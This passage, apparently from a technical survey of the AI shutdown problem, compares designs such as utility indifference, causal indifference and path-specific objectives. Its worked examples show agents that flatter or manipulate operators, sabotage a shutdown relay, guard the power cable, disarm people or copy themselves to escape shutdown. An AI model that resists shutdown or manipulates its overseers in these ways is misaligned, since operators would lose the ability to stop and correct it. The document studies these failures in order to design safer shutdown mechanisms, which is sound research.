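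Some others in the same discussion thought the difficulty comes from treating the agent as an expected-utility maximiser, since people and language models fit that description badly. One participant asked them for an architecture that is very intelligent, doesn't maximise expected utility, and still accepts a switch of goals. Another suggested agents with incomplete preferences, which for some pairs of options neither prefer one nor regard the two as equally good. A third worried that a capable enough agent might rewrite itself to make its preferences complete. None of these replies undermines the claim about switching, but they leave open whether switching was the hard part of the problem.

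*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) takes a related approach and tries to cover more of the desiderata. With each action, the agent can also choose to refuse any update to its goal without penalty. Being shut down counts as an update. The reward for an action is the value the original goal would assign if the agent took that action and refused all updates, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses and doesn't look further ahead.

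In Hudson's example, a robot crosses a grid towards a target. One tile on its way may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off to the side disables such requests. Going to the button takes extra time and gains the robot nothing, because its reward already treats refusing a request as carrying no penalty. The bonus then makes it prefer accepting the request to refusing, so it walks straight to the target and stops if asked.

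In the coin example, an agent that refused the arm's press would still get 0 on tails, so the arm is worth 5 and any penalty for using it rules it out. Hudson proves that the transformation works for every goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself, and that it doesn't reduce performance before the first request. An extension covers successors. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't discourage an agent from blocking updates when doing so carries no penalty, so designers must make sure that interfering with the update channel always carries at least a small one.

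### A die that moves the button

Interventions are odd things to build into a utility function, because buttons don't ordinarily move for no reason. Taylor showed how to do it with a hidden mechanism controlled by a three-sided die. The agent can see the button but not the die. With a very small probability ε, the die comes up "a" and the mechanism jams the button so that it can't go down. With probability ε, it comes up "b" and the mechanism pulls the button down. Otherwise, the button works normally.

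The agent's utility is q · U_N if the die shows a, (1 − q) · U_S if it shows b, and 0 in every ordinary case. The mechanism overrides all the usual causes of a press, so a jam physically implements do(B = 0) and a pull implements do(B = 1). The agent's expected utility is therefore ε times the causal indifference objective, so both lead to the same choices.

Until it sees the button, this agent works towards both objectives by gathering resources and putting off important decisions, because it will soon know which objective to follow. If the button goes down, the agent pursues U_S, because it now cares only about the case where the mechanism pulled the button down. If the button stays up, it pursues U_N. It has no reason to touch the button, since forcing it makes no difference in the cases the agent cares about. Those cases are extremely rare, however, and Taylor identified two problems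 that follow from ignoring all the others, crediting Yudkowsky with pointing out the second.

The agent makes bad bets. Suppose people try to press the button with probability 0.4, and somebody offers a bet that pays 3 if they tried and the button stayed up, costs 1 if they didn't try and it stayed up, and is void if it went down. The agent evaluates the bet as if the button were jammed in the up position, so it expects to gain 0.4 · 3 − 0.6 · 1 = 0.6 and accepts. But ordinarily the button goes down whenever somebody tries to press it, so the agent loses 1 with probability 0.6 and never wins. Anyone who expects the button to work normally could keep offering such bets and collect almost 0.6 on average each time.

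The agent also ignores warnings for the same reason. Suppose people will press the button if a coin lands heads, and the agent sees the coin. It must prepare in advance either to carry on, which is worth 5 if nobody presses, or to shut down, which is worth 6 if somebody does. The wrong preparation is worth 0. An agent that followed the coin would average 5.5. A causally indifferent agent with q at one half treats the button as independent of the coin, so it compares ½ · 5 with ½ · 6 and always prepares to shut down, which averages 3.

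An agent under causal indifference learns nothing about the button from watching people, so seeing them walk over to it gives the agent no reason to start winding down its work. People would like it to do so, even if the purpose of the design was to make the agent ignore the route through the button.

Taylor's other problem, preventing resistance, is more worrying. If the die jams the button, people who try to press it will find that it doesn't work, and they may use other means to stop the agent, such as bombs. The U_N term counts only the cases with a jammed button, so the agent cares a great deal about what people do when the button fails.

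Suppose the task is worth 10 if nobody interferes. People try to press with probability 0.4, and if the button fails, they attack the agent and succeed half the time, leaving it with 0. Then

E[U_N | do(B = 0)] = 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · (½ · 10 + ½ · 0) = 8.

If the agent can disarm people beforehand by giving up 1 unit of utility, it gets 9 for certain, so it disarms them. In ordinary cases the button works and nobody needs another way to stop the agent, so disarming people wastes 1 unit and leaves them without a backup. Talking people out of ever wanting to press the button would be worth just as much to the agent if it also meant giving up 1 unit. Intervening on the button cuts the arrow from the agent to the button but leaves the one from the agent to people's wishes.

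People could promise not to use bombs if the button fails. Taylor considered this brittle and unrealistic, and it would leave people without a backup when they need one. Taylor thought a better design would avoid causal counterfactuals altogether but was quite unsure whether such a design exists.

The problem probably extends to other designs that imagine the agent continuing after a press. Karl's payment depends on what a U_N-maximiser would achieve after people press the button and see the maximiser keep going, and those people might well fight back. The agent would then have a reason to disarm them, and possibly to avoid the press. Hudson sets this aside by assuming that the agent loses nothing by refusing an update, which holds only if people don't react to a refusal.

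*Stop button* moves the intervention from the button to people's wish to press it. This gives the agent a reason to keep people alive, because a dead person can't reveal whether they would have wanted to press it. But this doesn't handle delegation. If people decide that a plan already under way is bad, the agent will let them stop it and might even help, but the agent has no reason to connect the plan to the same button.

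### Two negotiators in one agent

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell keep the interventions but replace the fixed weighting with a negotiation between two subagents within the agent. One maximises U_N under do(B = 0), and the other maximises U_S under do(B = 1). They must agree on every action, and if either vetoes, the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

The U_N subagent is certain that the button will stay up, and the U_S subagent is certain that it will go down. They therefore bet all their influence on it. The U_N subagent promises to hand over control if the button goes down, and the U_S subagent promises to hand over control if it stays up. Whichever is right runs the agent from then on. Before the press, the veto protects both of them. If the U_N subagent proposes to build a machine that can't be stopped, the U_S subagent refuses. Wentworth and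 Lorell also expect that neither subagent will try to influence the button, but they are least sure of this claim, because outside parties with normal beliefs might offer bets that give the subagents a reason to.

A commenter tried to show that the subagents would manage the news together. Suppose somebody has entered the agent in a lottery, and winning would give it control of the button. Three cases are equally likely:

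| Case | U_N | U_S |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody presses | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody presses | 0 | 0 |
| The agent wins and controls the button | 6 | −6 |

If the subagents condition on the button, both benefit from agreeing to leave it up after a win. The unpressed cases then average 3 for U_N, and the pressed cases average 0 for U_S. Agreeing to press it after a win would give them 0 and −3. But the design uses interventions, so each subagent averages over all three cases with the button fixed. The U_N subagent expects 2 and the U_S subagent expects −2 whatever they agree to, so neither gains by influencing the button. The commenter conceded that the objection had assumed conditioning.

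A harder objection to dismiss arises when the agent acts over many rounds. Suppose the U_N subagent proposes a successor that serves U_N for good if nobody presses the button in the first round, and serves U_S otherwise. The U_S subagent agrees because it is certain the button will be pressed in the first round. But a first-round press is unlikely, and without one the successor has a reason to destroy the button. Wentworth and Lorell's general version seems to answer this objection by having a separate subagent for each time at which somebody might first press. The subagent for a press in round five, for example, expects to lose from the deal and can veto it.

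The veto makes the default action important. If doing nothing is the best option under U_S, the U_S subagent will veto everything and the agent will never do any work.

One commenter observed that the agent will also make bad bets again, wagering heavily that the button doesn't depend on the people pressing it. The proposed patch is another subagent that uses the true probabilities and cares only about making money on the agent's internal bets. Nobody has shown whether that subagent would bring back an interest in the button. The person who suggested the patch would like to avoid such bets but expects corrigible agents to be inefficient in at least some ways. Another comment on the proposal argues that acting on false beliefs violates one of the original requirements, that the agent stay competent.

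### Can an indifferent agent bet sensibly?

The bad bets turn up in so many designs because they are the price of a certain kind of indifference. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent can always satisfy two reasonable-looking conditions without having circular preferences. They concern a utility function U and an event that the agent should be indifferent to:

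- Sane pure bets: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected U.
- Weak indifference: if one action has higher expected U both when the event happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action, however the two actions affect the event's probability.

The proof uses a war that either Northland or Southland will win. An agent can bet on the winner by sending a courier to one of the countries. The courier is a persuasive pacifist who will probably talk the local king into surrendering, so the country he visits has only a 0.1 chance of winning. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet on that country's enemy.

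| Courier goes to | Bet on | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

NS means sending the courier to Northland and betting on Southland, and the other pairs of letters follow the same pattern. Sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer NS to NN, because the chances in the war are the same and 0.8 is greater than 0.1. Weak indifference requires it to prefer SS to NS, because SS is better by 0.1 whoever wins. By the same reasoning, it must prefer SN to SS, and NN to SN, so its preferences form a cycle. The post shows how to build a similar case for any utility function that ranks some outcome above another.

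In one commenter's translation of the war into shutdown terms, a Northland victory stands for no shutdown. Visiting Northland stands for looking dangerous, which makes people likely to press the button, and visiting Southland stands for looking safe. The bets stand for either long projects that produce value only if the agent keeps running or cautious work that people can interrupt without losing anything.

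The 2015 payment falls under the theorem, and so do the bets against shutdown that its agent accepts at any odds. Weak indifference uses conditional averages, but replacing them with interventions doesn't help. The payoffs in the war depend only on the action and the winner, so setting the winner from outside gives the same numbers as observing who won. With U in both terms and q at one half, causal indifference gives NN and SS a score of 0.5, and NS and SN a score of 0.4. The agent therefore takes an action with an expected utility of 0.1 when it could have had 0.8. Its preferences are not circular, and the die shows that an ordinary utility function can represent them, but the agent gives up sane pure bets.

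Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three similar theorems showing that agents that satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause a button press, even when they have to give something up to do so. Thornley's later design has the agent compare only histories of the same length, so that it gains nothing by extending its life. Hudson objects that this agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed, which looks like another bad bet.

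The theorem is sound, so avoiding its conclusion means rejecting one of its premises. A commenter suggested letting the agent randomise. An even mix of NS and SN yields 0.8 whoever wins, and with these numbers neither condition ranks any other pure or mixed option above it. But the preferences among the four original actions still form a cycle. The agent must also stick to the result of its coin toss, because if the toss selects NS, an agent following weak indifference will immediately prefer to switch to SS.

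Sane pure bets is the weaker premise. A commenter imagines an AI that uses nanomedicine to raise human intelligence. It could run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that raises intelligence sooner but also makes everybody love the AI and never want to shut it down. If the chance of a press is practically zero either way, sane pure bets requires releasing the virus, because that scores higher on U_N. Two actions can make a press equally unlikely even if only one leaves people free to decide.

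For U_N, the sane pure bets condition also requires the agent to care how its original task fares after a shutdown. Another commenter didn't want an agent to make contingency plans for that case, and proposed that it compare actions only by what happens while its switch is on. The war no longer produces a circle under this rule. But the proof's author replied that such an agent would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will turn the switch off. The post recommends looking for designs that break one of the conditions in clear and limited ways. Capping the size of the agent's bets might be one example.

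Weak indifference has also been challenged. Several commenters doubted that operators want an indifferent agent, since a button press can be evidence that things are going badly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) keeps the demand that, in specified circumstances, agents not try to prevent shutdown requests, but drops the demand that they not cause them. It doesn't assume that encouraging a shutdown is wrong when the agent's own actions would lead to catastrophe.

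Without that demand, the preferences are no longer circular. The agent must still prefer NN to SN, which means refusing to give anything up to prevent a shutdown. But it no longer has to prefer SS to NS, so it may give something up to cause one. The remaining preferences rank NS first, then NN, SN and SS. An agent that chooses NS bets that people will shut it down and then makes itself look dangerous, encouraging a shutdown for profit when there is no catastrophe to avert.

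## What happens when the graph lacks an arrow or the cut is in the wrong place?

A design that removes one causal route from an agent's objective leaves the other routes in place, including those the designers overlooked, like the power cable. The agent may also gain by interfering with its own shutdown if some route bypasses the point where the designers cut the graph. Path-specific objectives depend most heavily on an accurate graph because they let designers choose exactly where to cut.

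### Counting only some effects

The idea comes from statistics. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl considers a drug that gives some patients a headache. These patients take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still be effective if it no longer caused headaches.

Setting everybody's headache to zero wouldn't answer this. People also get headaches that have nothing to do with the drug, and they would go on taking aspirin for those. The manufacturer wants to remove only the link from drug to headache. Pearl therefore asks how well each patient would do on the drug while taking only as much aspirin as that patient would have taken without it:

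E[Y(x, Z(x*))] − E[Y(x*)]

Here Y is recovery, Z is the amount of aspirin, x means taking the drug and x* means not taking it. Z(x*) is the amount of aspirin a patient would have taken without the drug, so the first term includes the drug's direct effect but not its effect through aspirin.

A path-specific effect does the same for any chosen set of paths. Variables behave as if the treatment had its "active value" along those paths and its "baseline value" along all others, as Nabi and Shpitser explain in *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017).

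Cutting an arrow differs from fixing a variable. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014) distinguishes interventions on nodes, edges and paths. A node intervention gives a variable a new value for everything downstream of it. An edge intervention gives it a new value for only one of its direct effects, while the rest still respond to the old value. Designers of an agent with an off-button can likewise fix the button event itself, or they can cut a single arrow on a path to it, so that the variable at the end of that arrow responds to an imagined default action instead of the agent's real one.

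### What Proposition 1 proves

Farquhar and colleagues turn this way of measuring effects into an objective. The designer chooses a default action ā and a subgraph G′ containing only the arrows along which effects should count. The agent scores each possible action a by its effect on utility along G′, compared with ā. It assumes it will later follow the policy it currently expects to follow.

In the proof, Z is the delicate state and S is the robust state, which is everything else. In a shutdown problem, Z could be the button event B. The agent's actions can influence both Z and S, which can also influence each other. Farquhar and colleagues get G′ by deleting every arrow into future values of Z from S or from the agent's present and later actions. Deleting the arrows from S matters because an action could otherwise change Z by changing S.

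Proposition 1 states that G′ permits no instrumental control incentive over Z. It also states that, apart from a constant, the score of an action is

U(a, Z(ā)),

the utility that would result if the agent took action a while Z developed as it would have under the default.

In the proof, the path criterion rules out the incentive because no directed path in G′ leads from the action to Z. By Pearl's definition, each variable at the end of a deleted arrow receives the value the arrow would have carried under ā. The deletions block every path from the action to Z, so Z always takes its default value. The constant is the expected utility under ā and doesn't affect how the actions rank.

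The default value must replace the real one everywhere, including where Z influences S. Farquhar and colleagues note that work on reward tampering often assumes that the delicate state does not influence S. A button does, because pressing it stops the agent's work. Suppose designers reward an agent for each paperclip and insert the default value of B only into the formula for its reward. A real press would still stop production, so the agent would make fewer paperclips and have a reason to prevent the press.

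The proof concerns only G′. If the designers' original graph lacked an arrow, they couldn't have deleted it, and G′ lacks it too. The proof is still valid, and nothing in it reveals the omission.

How much a missing arrow matters depends on where the agent's reward comes from. If designers train the agent entirely in a simulator built from their graph, it gets no reward for using the missing arrow. Farquhar and colleagues compute their objective in simulation, but this protects the designers only as long as the agent doesn't keep learning in the real world.

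### Two graphs for the same data

Designers may not be able to detect a missing arrow by watching the agent. Carey gives an example in which the agent's decision D is 0 or 1 and another variable W always equals D. Utility is W + D in one model and 2D in the other:

| Decision | W | Utility if U = W + D | Utility if U = 2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D = 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The models make the same predictions for every policy, including policies that choose at random, but only the first has an arrow from W to utility. To test for an incentive, suppose the agent chooses D = 1 while W takes the value it would have had under D = 0. Utility falls to 1 in the first model and stays at 2 in the second, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive over W only in the first.

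Varying the agent's decision can't settle which model is right, because W changes along with it. The test is to choose D = 1 while separately holding W at 0. If utility is then 1, the arrow exists. Everitt and colleagues, who published the same example earlier, note that some 1990s definitions of a causal influence diagram accept both graphs. Those definitions require a graph to be right about the effects of decisions, but not of other variables.

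Carey's other example has an arrow pointing the wrong way. In one model, Y is 0 or 1 at random and W copies it. In the other, W is random and Y copies it. Utility is W + D in both. The two variables always match, so again the models fit the same data under every policy. If Y causes W and each value is equally likely, an agent that could set Y would raise its best average utility from 1.5 to 2. If W causes Y, setting Y would not change its utility. The graphs also differ on whether a change in Y could influence the agent's decision. An experimenter can tell the models apart by setting Y and checking whether W changes to match.

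A reversed arrow could make a broken off-button look as if it works. Suppose the designers believe that pressing the button sends the agent a signal to stop. In fact, the signal is an overheating warning, which makes the agent stop and also prompts the operator to press the button. So far, the agent has stopped every time the operator pressed the button. But if the operator presses it when nothing is overheating, the agent keeps running. Pressing the button at random times would reveal the mistake.

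Carey and Everitt account for this in their definition of obedience, which requires the agent to shut down under do(B = 1). Their weaker condition requires only that the agent shut down whenever a request happens to occur, and the agent with the overheating warning could meet it.

### Flattery and a broken relay

An example with made-up numbers shows why the position of a cut matters. An agent gets a utility of 100 if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. Its operator requests a shutdown (B = 1) with probability 0.4. The agent can lower this probability to 0.1 by flattering the operator, which reduces its utility by 1.

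An agent with no cut in its objective expects 0.6 · 100 = 60 if it doesn't flatter the operator and 0.9 · 100 − 1 = 89 if it does, so it flatters. If the designers fix the request at its default, which is what the operator would have done without flattery, the agent must assume that the probability of a request is 0.4 whatever it does. It then expects 0.6 · 100 − 1 = 59 if it flatters and 60 if it doesn't, so it has no reason to flatter.

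Other designers might realise that flattery makes the operator trust the agent's work, and cut only the arrow from flattery to trust. But flattery also puts the operator in a good mood, which isn't in their graph. Suppose the good mood alone lowers the probability of a request to 0.2. Flattery is then worth 0.8 · 100 − 1 = 79, which is less than before but still well above 60.

Cutting one arrow can create an incentive that wasn't there before. Suppose instead that flattery makes the operator suspicious, which raises the probability of a request by 0.2, but also improves the operator's mood, which lowers that probability by 0.2. The effects cancel, so an ordinary agent has no reason to flatter. If the designers know only about the suspicion and cut that arrow, the agent counts only the effect on mood. The value it assigns to flattery rises from 59 to 79, so it starts flattering.

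Even a randomised trial of flattery would find no effect on requests here. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) calls data unfaithful if one variable causes another but the two are statistically independent, and points out that nobody can learn the causal graph from such data.

Fixing the request avoids both problems, but only if the agent can't influence the source of the default. A missing arrow can lead designers to break this rule without noticing. Suppose they predict the default from the operator's current mood because they believe the agent doesn't affect it. Flattery improves the mood and lowers the predicted probability to 0.2, so flattery is again worth 79.

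Now suppose the request reaches the machine through a relay. The agent can disable the relay, at a cost of 1, so that half of all requests fail. With the request fixed at its default, the operator still asks for a shutdown with probability 0.4, but the agent shuts down with probability only 0.2. Disabling the relay is therefore worth 0.8 · 100 − 1 = 79, compared with 60 for leaving it alone. The causal path is

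action → relay → shutdown → utility

and it doesn't pass through the request, so fixing the request has no effect on it.

An ordinary agent that could do only one of the two would choose flattery, because 89 is more than 79. Once the designers fix the request, the agent sabotages the relay instead. Carey and colleagues warned about this kind of substitution in 2020, writing that the absence of an incentive over one variable matters in practice only if no other variable can act as a proxy for it.

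The designers could move their intervention further along the path and fix the shutdown at its default. Disabling the relay would then be worth 59. But suppose the agent can also start a copy of itself on another machine, and the copy will finish the task if the original shuts down. Starting the copy reduces utility by 1, so it is worth 100 − 1 = 99, and the causal path from the copy to utility doesn't pass through the original's shutdown. Moving the intervention closer to utility blocks more paths, but it also removes more of what the agent is supposed to care about. If the designers fixed utility itself, the agent would have no reason to do anything.

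In general, fixing a variable protects against unknown arrows into it. The designers can overlook the operator's mood and similar influences, because none of them changes a value that comes from elsewhere. Fixing the variable doesn't protect against an overlooked route that goes around it. Cutting a single arrow protects against neither kind of omission.

### Why causal indifference protects the relay

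Causal indifference also sets the request from outside, but it gives the agent a reason to leave the relay alone, just as it gave the agent a reason to build machinery that stops. Carey and Everitt weight the method's two terms equally and use a shutdown utility U_S that is 0 if the agent shuts down and −k if it doesn't, where k is positive.

In the U_N term, under do(B = 0), there is no request to escape, so disabling the relay subtracts only 1. In the U_S term, under do(B = 1), a request is certain, and the disabled relay makes it fail half the time, which subtracts k/2. With k = 200, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, compared with 100 for doing nothing. Flattery is worth 99, whether it works through trust, mood or something else, because both terms fix the request.

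| Objective | Do nothing | Flatter | Disable the relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 60 | 89 | 79 |
| Arrow from flattery to trust cut | 60 | 79 | 79 |
| Request fixed at its default | 60 | 59 | 79 |
| Causal indifference, k = 200 | 100 | 99 | −1 |

The last two objectives treat flattery's influence on the request in much the same way, but they differ in what they reward after a request. When the designers fix the request at its default, the agent still receives the full 100 if a request fails, so sabotage increases its reward. Causal indifference uses U_N only when there is no request, and uses U_S to score the agent's response to a request.

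The designers could add a similar penalty to the path-specific objective. If the agent lost k whenever it kept running after a request, disabling the relay would be worth 79 − 0.2k, which is less than 60 once k exceeds 95. The protection therefore comes from scoring what happens after a request, which cutting the arrow doesn't do.

The size of k needed depends on what the agent could gain from sabotage. Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference produces an obedient agent for a large enough k, provided that obedience is possible and the agent leaves its operator able to recognise when a shutdown is needed. Their proof works if k exceeds twice the most the agent can expect from its task without a request, divided by the probability that a request fails. With the numbers here, that is 2 · 100 / 0.5 = 400. For sabotage that makes one request in a thousand fail, it is 200,000. These figures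 allow for the worst case. A much smaller k is enough if, as with the relay, sabotage brings no benefit when there is no request.

The designers don't have to include the relay in their graph for this to work. The agent needs to know that disabling the relay makes shutdown less likely, and U_S must reflect the failure. The design therefore depends somewhat less on drawing the right arrows and more on defining shutdown correctly. Carey and Everitt count the agent as shut down only if its subagents have also shut down, which should cover the copy on another machine. They acknowledge that shutdown is harder to define for more advanced systems. Suddenly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has handed its work to other agents might achieve little.

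The cut does not block causal paths that bypass both the request and the agent's response to it. Suppose that, when there is no request, the operator pulls out the power cable with probability 0.1, and the agent can give up 1 unit of utility to guard the cable. Under do(B = 0), the agent's expected utility is 99 if it guards the cable and 90 if it doesn't. Under do(B = 1), it shuts down and gets 0 either way. A causally indifferent agent therefore guards the cable. The U_S term doesn't discourage this, because the agent can still obey requests when the cable is guarded. Taylor's agent has a similar incentive to disarm people in case the button jams.

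An agent may also be rewarded directly for manipulation. In an example by Carey and Everitt, a person wants an agent to shut down half the time. They ask for a shutdown exactly when they want one, unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they may fail to ask. The agent gets a small reward for manipulating the person, so under either utility indifference or causal indifference it does so and then obeys whatever request it receives. The person's average utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the agent had shut down.

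The same would happen in the flattery example if flattery raised the agent's payoff by 1 instead of lowering it by 1. With the request fixed at its default, the agent would get 61 from flattery and 60 from doing nothing. It would flatter, and the probability of a real request would fall from 0.4 to 0.1 as a side effect. The 2023 tutorial by Carey and colleagues contrasts path-specific objectives, under which an agent doesn't try to change something, with impact measures, under which it tries to avoid changing it. Only an impact measure would give this agent a reason not to flatter.

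### Cutting a useful influence

A cut can also remove influence that the designers want to keep. Suppose the agent's work develops a fault that makes carrying on worth −200, and only a shutdown by the operator can prevent the damage. The operator will request a shutdown with probability 0.4 if the agent stays silent and with certainty if it gives a warning. The agent loses 1 by giving a warning. An ordinary agent compares 0.6 · (−200) = −120 for silence with −1 for a warning, so it warns the operator. If the designers fix the request at its default, the agent has to assume that a warning won't change the request. A warning is then worth −121, so the agent stays silent. Pearl describes a drug that works only with aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. Holding the patient's aspirin intake at what it would be without the drug makes the drug look useless, just as fixing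 the request makes the warning look useless.

A narrower cut could avoid this. Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommender system that earns reward for clicks and can get more of them by changing users' opinions. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original opinions. The system then still has an incentive to choose posts that users like, but not to change what they like. Similarly, designers could cut the routes from flattery to the request and leave those from honest warnings. But they would have to find every route from flattery, including the one through the operator's mood, whereas fixing the request would block them all.

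## What happens when the button event is modelled wrongly?

Fixing a request from outside blocks every route into it, but designers must first decide which event counts as the request. A shutdown takes several steps, and any one of them can fail while the others work:

wish → request → signal → decision to obey → halt

The operator knows enough about what the agent is doing to make an informed decision to stop it. They request this, perhaps by pushing a button, and a signal carries the request to the software. The agent then decides whether to obey. If it obeys, the system halts, along with any copies or subagents it has made.

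### Placing the button event along the chain

Designers can apply causal indifference at any of these links, setting the chosen link to "carry on" or "stop" from outside and letting the later links respond normally. The agent then has a reason to keep the later links working, because it scores badly on U_S if a "stop" doesn't get through. It has no such reason to maintain the earlier links, because the objective sets the chosen link's value regardless of what happens before it.

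The 2015 description of corrigibility includes a tendency to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least to tell the programmers when these have broken. Suppose the relay that carries requests to the software is already faulty and loses half of them. The agent can repair the relay, but this lowers the agent's payoff by 1. As in the earlier relay example, the agent gets 100 for the task and −200 for continuing after a "stop".

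If the designers set the request from outside, leaving the relay broken scores 100 − 100 = 0 and repairing it scores 99, so the agent repairs it. If they set the signal instead, the agent calculates as if the signal always arrives. Leaving the relay broken then scores 100 and repairing it still scores 99, so the agent leaves it broken.

| Link set from outside | What the agent looks after | What it may work against | Repairs the relay? |
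|---|---|---|---|
| Wish | Access to the button, the relay, its own obedience, the halt | Accidental presses | Yes |
| Request | The relay, its own obedience, the halt | Other ways of stopping it, such as cutting the power | Yes |
| Signal | Its own obedience, the halt | The same, especially once the button seems dead | No |
| Decision to obey | The halt | The same | No |
| Halt | Nothing | People's attempts to undo its work | No |

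An agent that is indifferent to whether a request is made will repair the relay but won't unlock the door to the room where the button is, because an operator stuck outside hasn't made a request and the objective ignores how requests come about. If the designers instead make the agent indifferent to whether it decides to obey, it has no reason even to listen for a signal, so something else must make its decisions follow requests. If they make it indifferent to whether it halts, it has no reason to remain able to stop. Carey warns that a system might copy itself and keep influencing the world after a shutdown.

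Taylor found that an agent whose button might jam has an incentive to prevent resistance, and setting an early link also weakens that incentive. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* attributes the incentive, and the agent's bad bets, to its strange beliefs about how button presses relate to people's intentions. If the designers set the signal to "carry on", the agent has to imagine people wanting to stop it and finding that they can't. If they set the wish instead, the agent imagines people who don't want to stop it, so it has no resistance to prevent.

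Under the 2015 compensation scheme, the agent leaves the relay broken wherever designers place B, because the compensation cancels any loss from a failed shutdown. Carey and Everitt point out that such an agent may have no incentive to preserve equipment it needs only during a shutdown.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt's model covers most of this chain:

first action → B → second decision → halt → V

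Here B is the request, and V is the operator's own utility, which the 2015 model left out. An outcome with V = 0 is neutral, so a policy is acceptable if E[V] is at least 0. The model doesn't assume that the operator is rational. Write V_halt for the value V would have if the system halted, and x for the information the operator has when deciding whether to make a request. The paper then defines three properties:

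- The agent is obedient if it halts whenever somebody makes a request, including requests that would not have occurred by themselves: P(halt | do(B = 1)) = 1.
- The operator is vigilant if they request a shutdown whenever they should: if E[V | x] < E[V_halt | x], then B = 1. The agent's policy must ensure this with probability 1.
- The agent is cautious if halting it does no harm on average: E[V_halt] ≥ 0.

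Together these conditions guarantee that E[V] is at least 0. When carrying on is worse than halting, a vigilant operator asks the agent to halt and an obedient agent does so, which gives the operator V_halt. In all other cases, the operator can expect at least as much as from halting. The average is therefore at least E[V_halt], which caution keeps at 0 or above.

Caution rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable. Suppose an agent takes over a town's water supply, so that halting it is worth −50, and then does work worth −10. Since −10 is better than −50, a vigilant operator doesn't ask the agent to stop. The agent therefore never disobeys a request, but the operator still ends up at −10.

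Vigilance depends on what the operator can see. Suppose one run in ten develops a hidden fault. Letting the agent carry on is worth 10 without the fault and −200 with it, and stopping it is worth 0. An operator who can't detect the fault averages 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 200 = −11 by letting every run continue, so they can be vigilant only by stopping every run, for an average of 0. An operator who is warned of the fault can stop only the faulty runs and average 9.

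The definitions still permit some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure and the manipulation together are better than a shutdown, a vigilant operator need not request one.

The paper also connects these properties to Alexander Turner's idea that people want corrigible systems because such systems won't obstruct them if they change their minds. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is non-obstructive in this sense exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance, provided that the change of mind doesn't itself make the operator less vigilant. The result doesn't require caution, so even the agent that controls the water supply could count as non-obstructive.

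An agent can also halt at the right times without being obedient. In the paper's chatbot example, half the users want the conversation to continue, which is worth 1 to them, and the other half lose 1 if it does. A chatbot that obeys users without manipulating them gives them an average value of 1/2. So does one that manipulates every user into asking for the opposite of what they want and then does the opposite of what they ask. This second chatbot would fail a user who simply wanted to be obeyed.

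### What the guarantees assume

Carey and Everitt give conditions under which both indifference designs produce safe shutdown, again with a U_S of −k for failing to halt. For utility indifference, Proposition 16 has four conditions:

1. Any first action that maximises E[U_N | B = 0] leaves the operator vigilant.
2. After any such action, the agent is still able to obey the requests that occur.
3. Every policy leaves some chance of a request and some chance of no request.
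4. Halting is harmless on average under every policy, so E[V_halt] ≥ 0.

Then, for some value of k, the agent is cautious, ensures vigilance and obeys every request that actually occurs. The paper calls this weak shutdown instructability.

Proposition 17, for causal indifference, has two:

1. Once k is large enough, every policy that maximises the objective leaves the operator vigilant and is cautious.
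2. At least one obedient policy exists.

This time the agent is obedient in the full sense. Causal indifference requires only that one obedient policy exist, because the U_S term gives the agent a reason to find it. Utility indifference gives no such reason, so Proposition 16 requires that obedience stay possible. It also requires both values of B to have nonzero probability, which rules out the undefined averages that Holtman encountered.

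Both results take vigilance directly from their first condition, and caution from the conditions as well. The proofs derive only obedience, which follows from a large enough k. The first condition, which Carey and Everitt call a bridging assumption, is that an agent with no stake in the request will leave the operator able to make the right request.

An indifferent agent gains nothing by changing the request, so it has no reason to lie in order to change it, but the operator may still decide on bad information. The operator with the hidden fault was badly informed before the agent did anything, and the agent won't make even a small sacrifice to warn them. The agent may also impair the operator's judgement while pursuing something else.

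### An obedient agent that leaves its operator worse off

Carey and Everitt's Example 25 is a case of this last kind. The operator wants a shutdown half the time, but both indifference designs manipulate the operator into not asking for one in half of those cases.

Carey and Everitt's printed formulas for the example contain errors and don't produce the average they state, so the payoffs here are slightly corrected to match it. Running is worth 1 to an operator who prefers it and −3 to one who prefers a shutdown, and halting is worth 0 to both.

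| Case | Probability | V if left alone | V if manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator prefers that it run | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Operator prefers a shutdown and would ask even if manipulated | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Operator prefers a shutdown but wouldn't ask if manipulated | 1/4 | 0 | −3 |
| Average | | 1/2 | −1/4 |

The agent's normal utility is 1 for running, plus a small amount γ for manipulating the operator. If it runs after a request, it loses β. Under utility indifference, the agent chooses its first action to maximise E[U_N | B = 0], which is 1 + γ with manipulation and 1 without, so it manipulates. It then obeys whatever request it receives. Under causal indifference, the U_N term under do(B = 0) has the same two values, and the U_S term is 0 either way because the agent halts under do(B = 1), so the agent again manipulates and then obeys.

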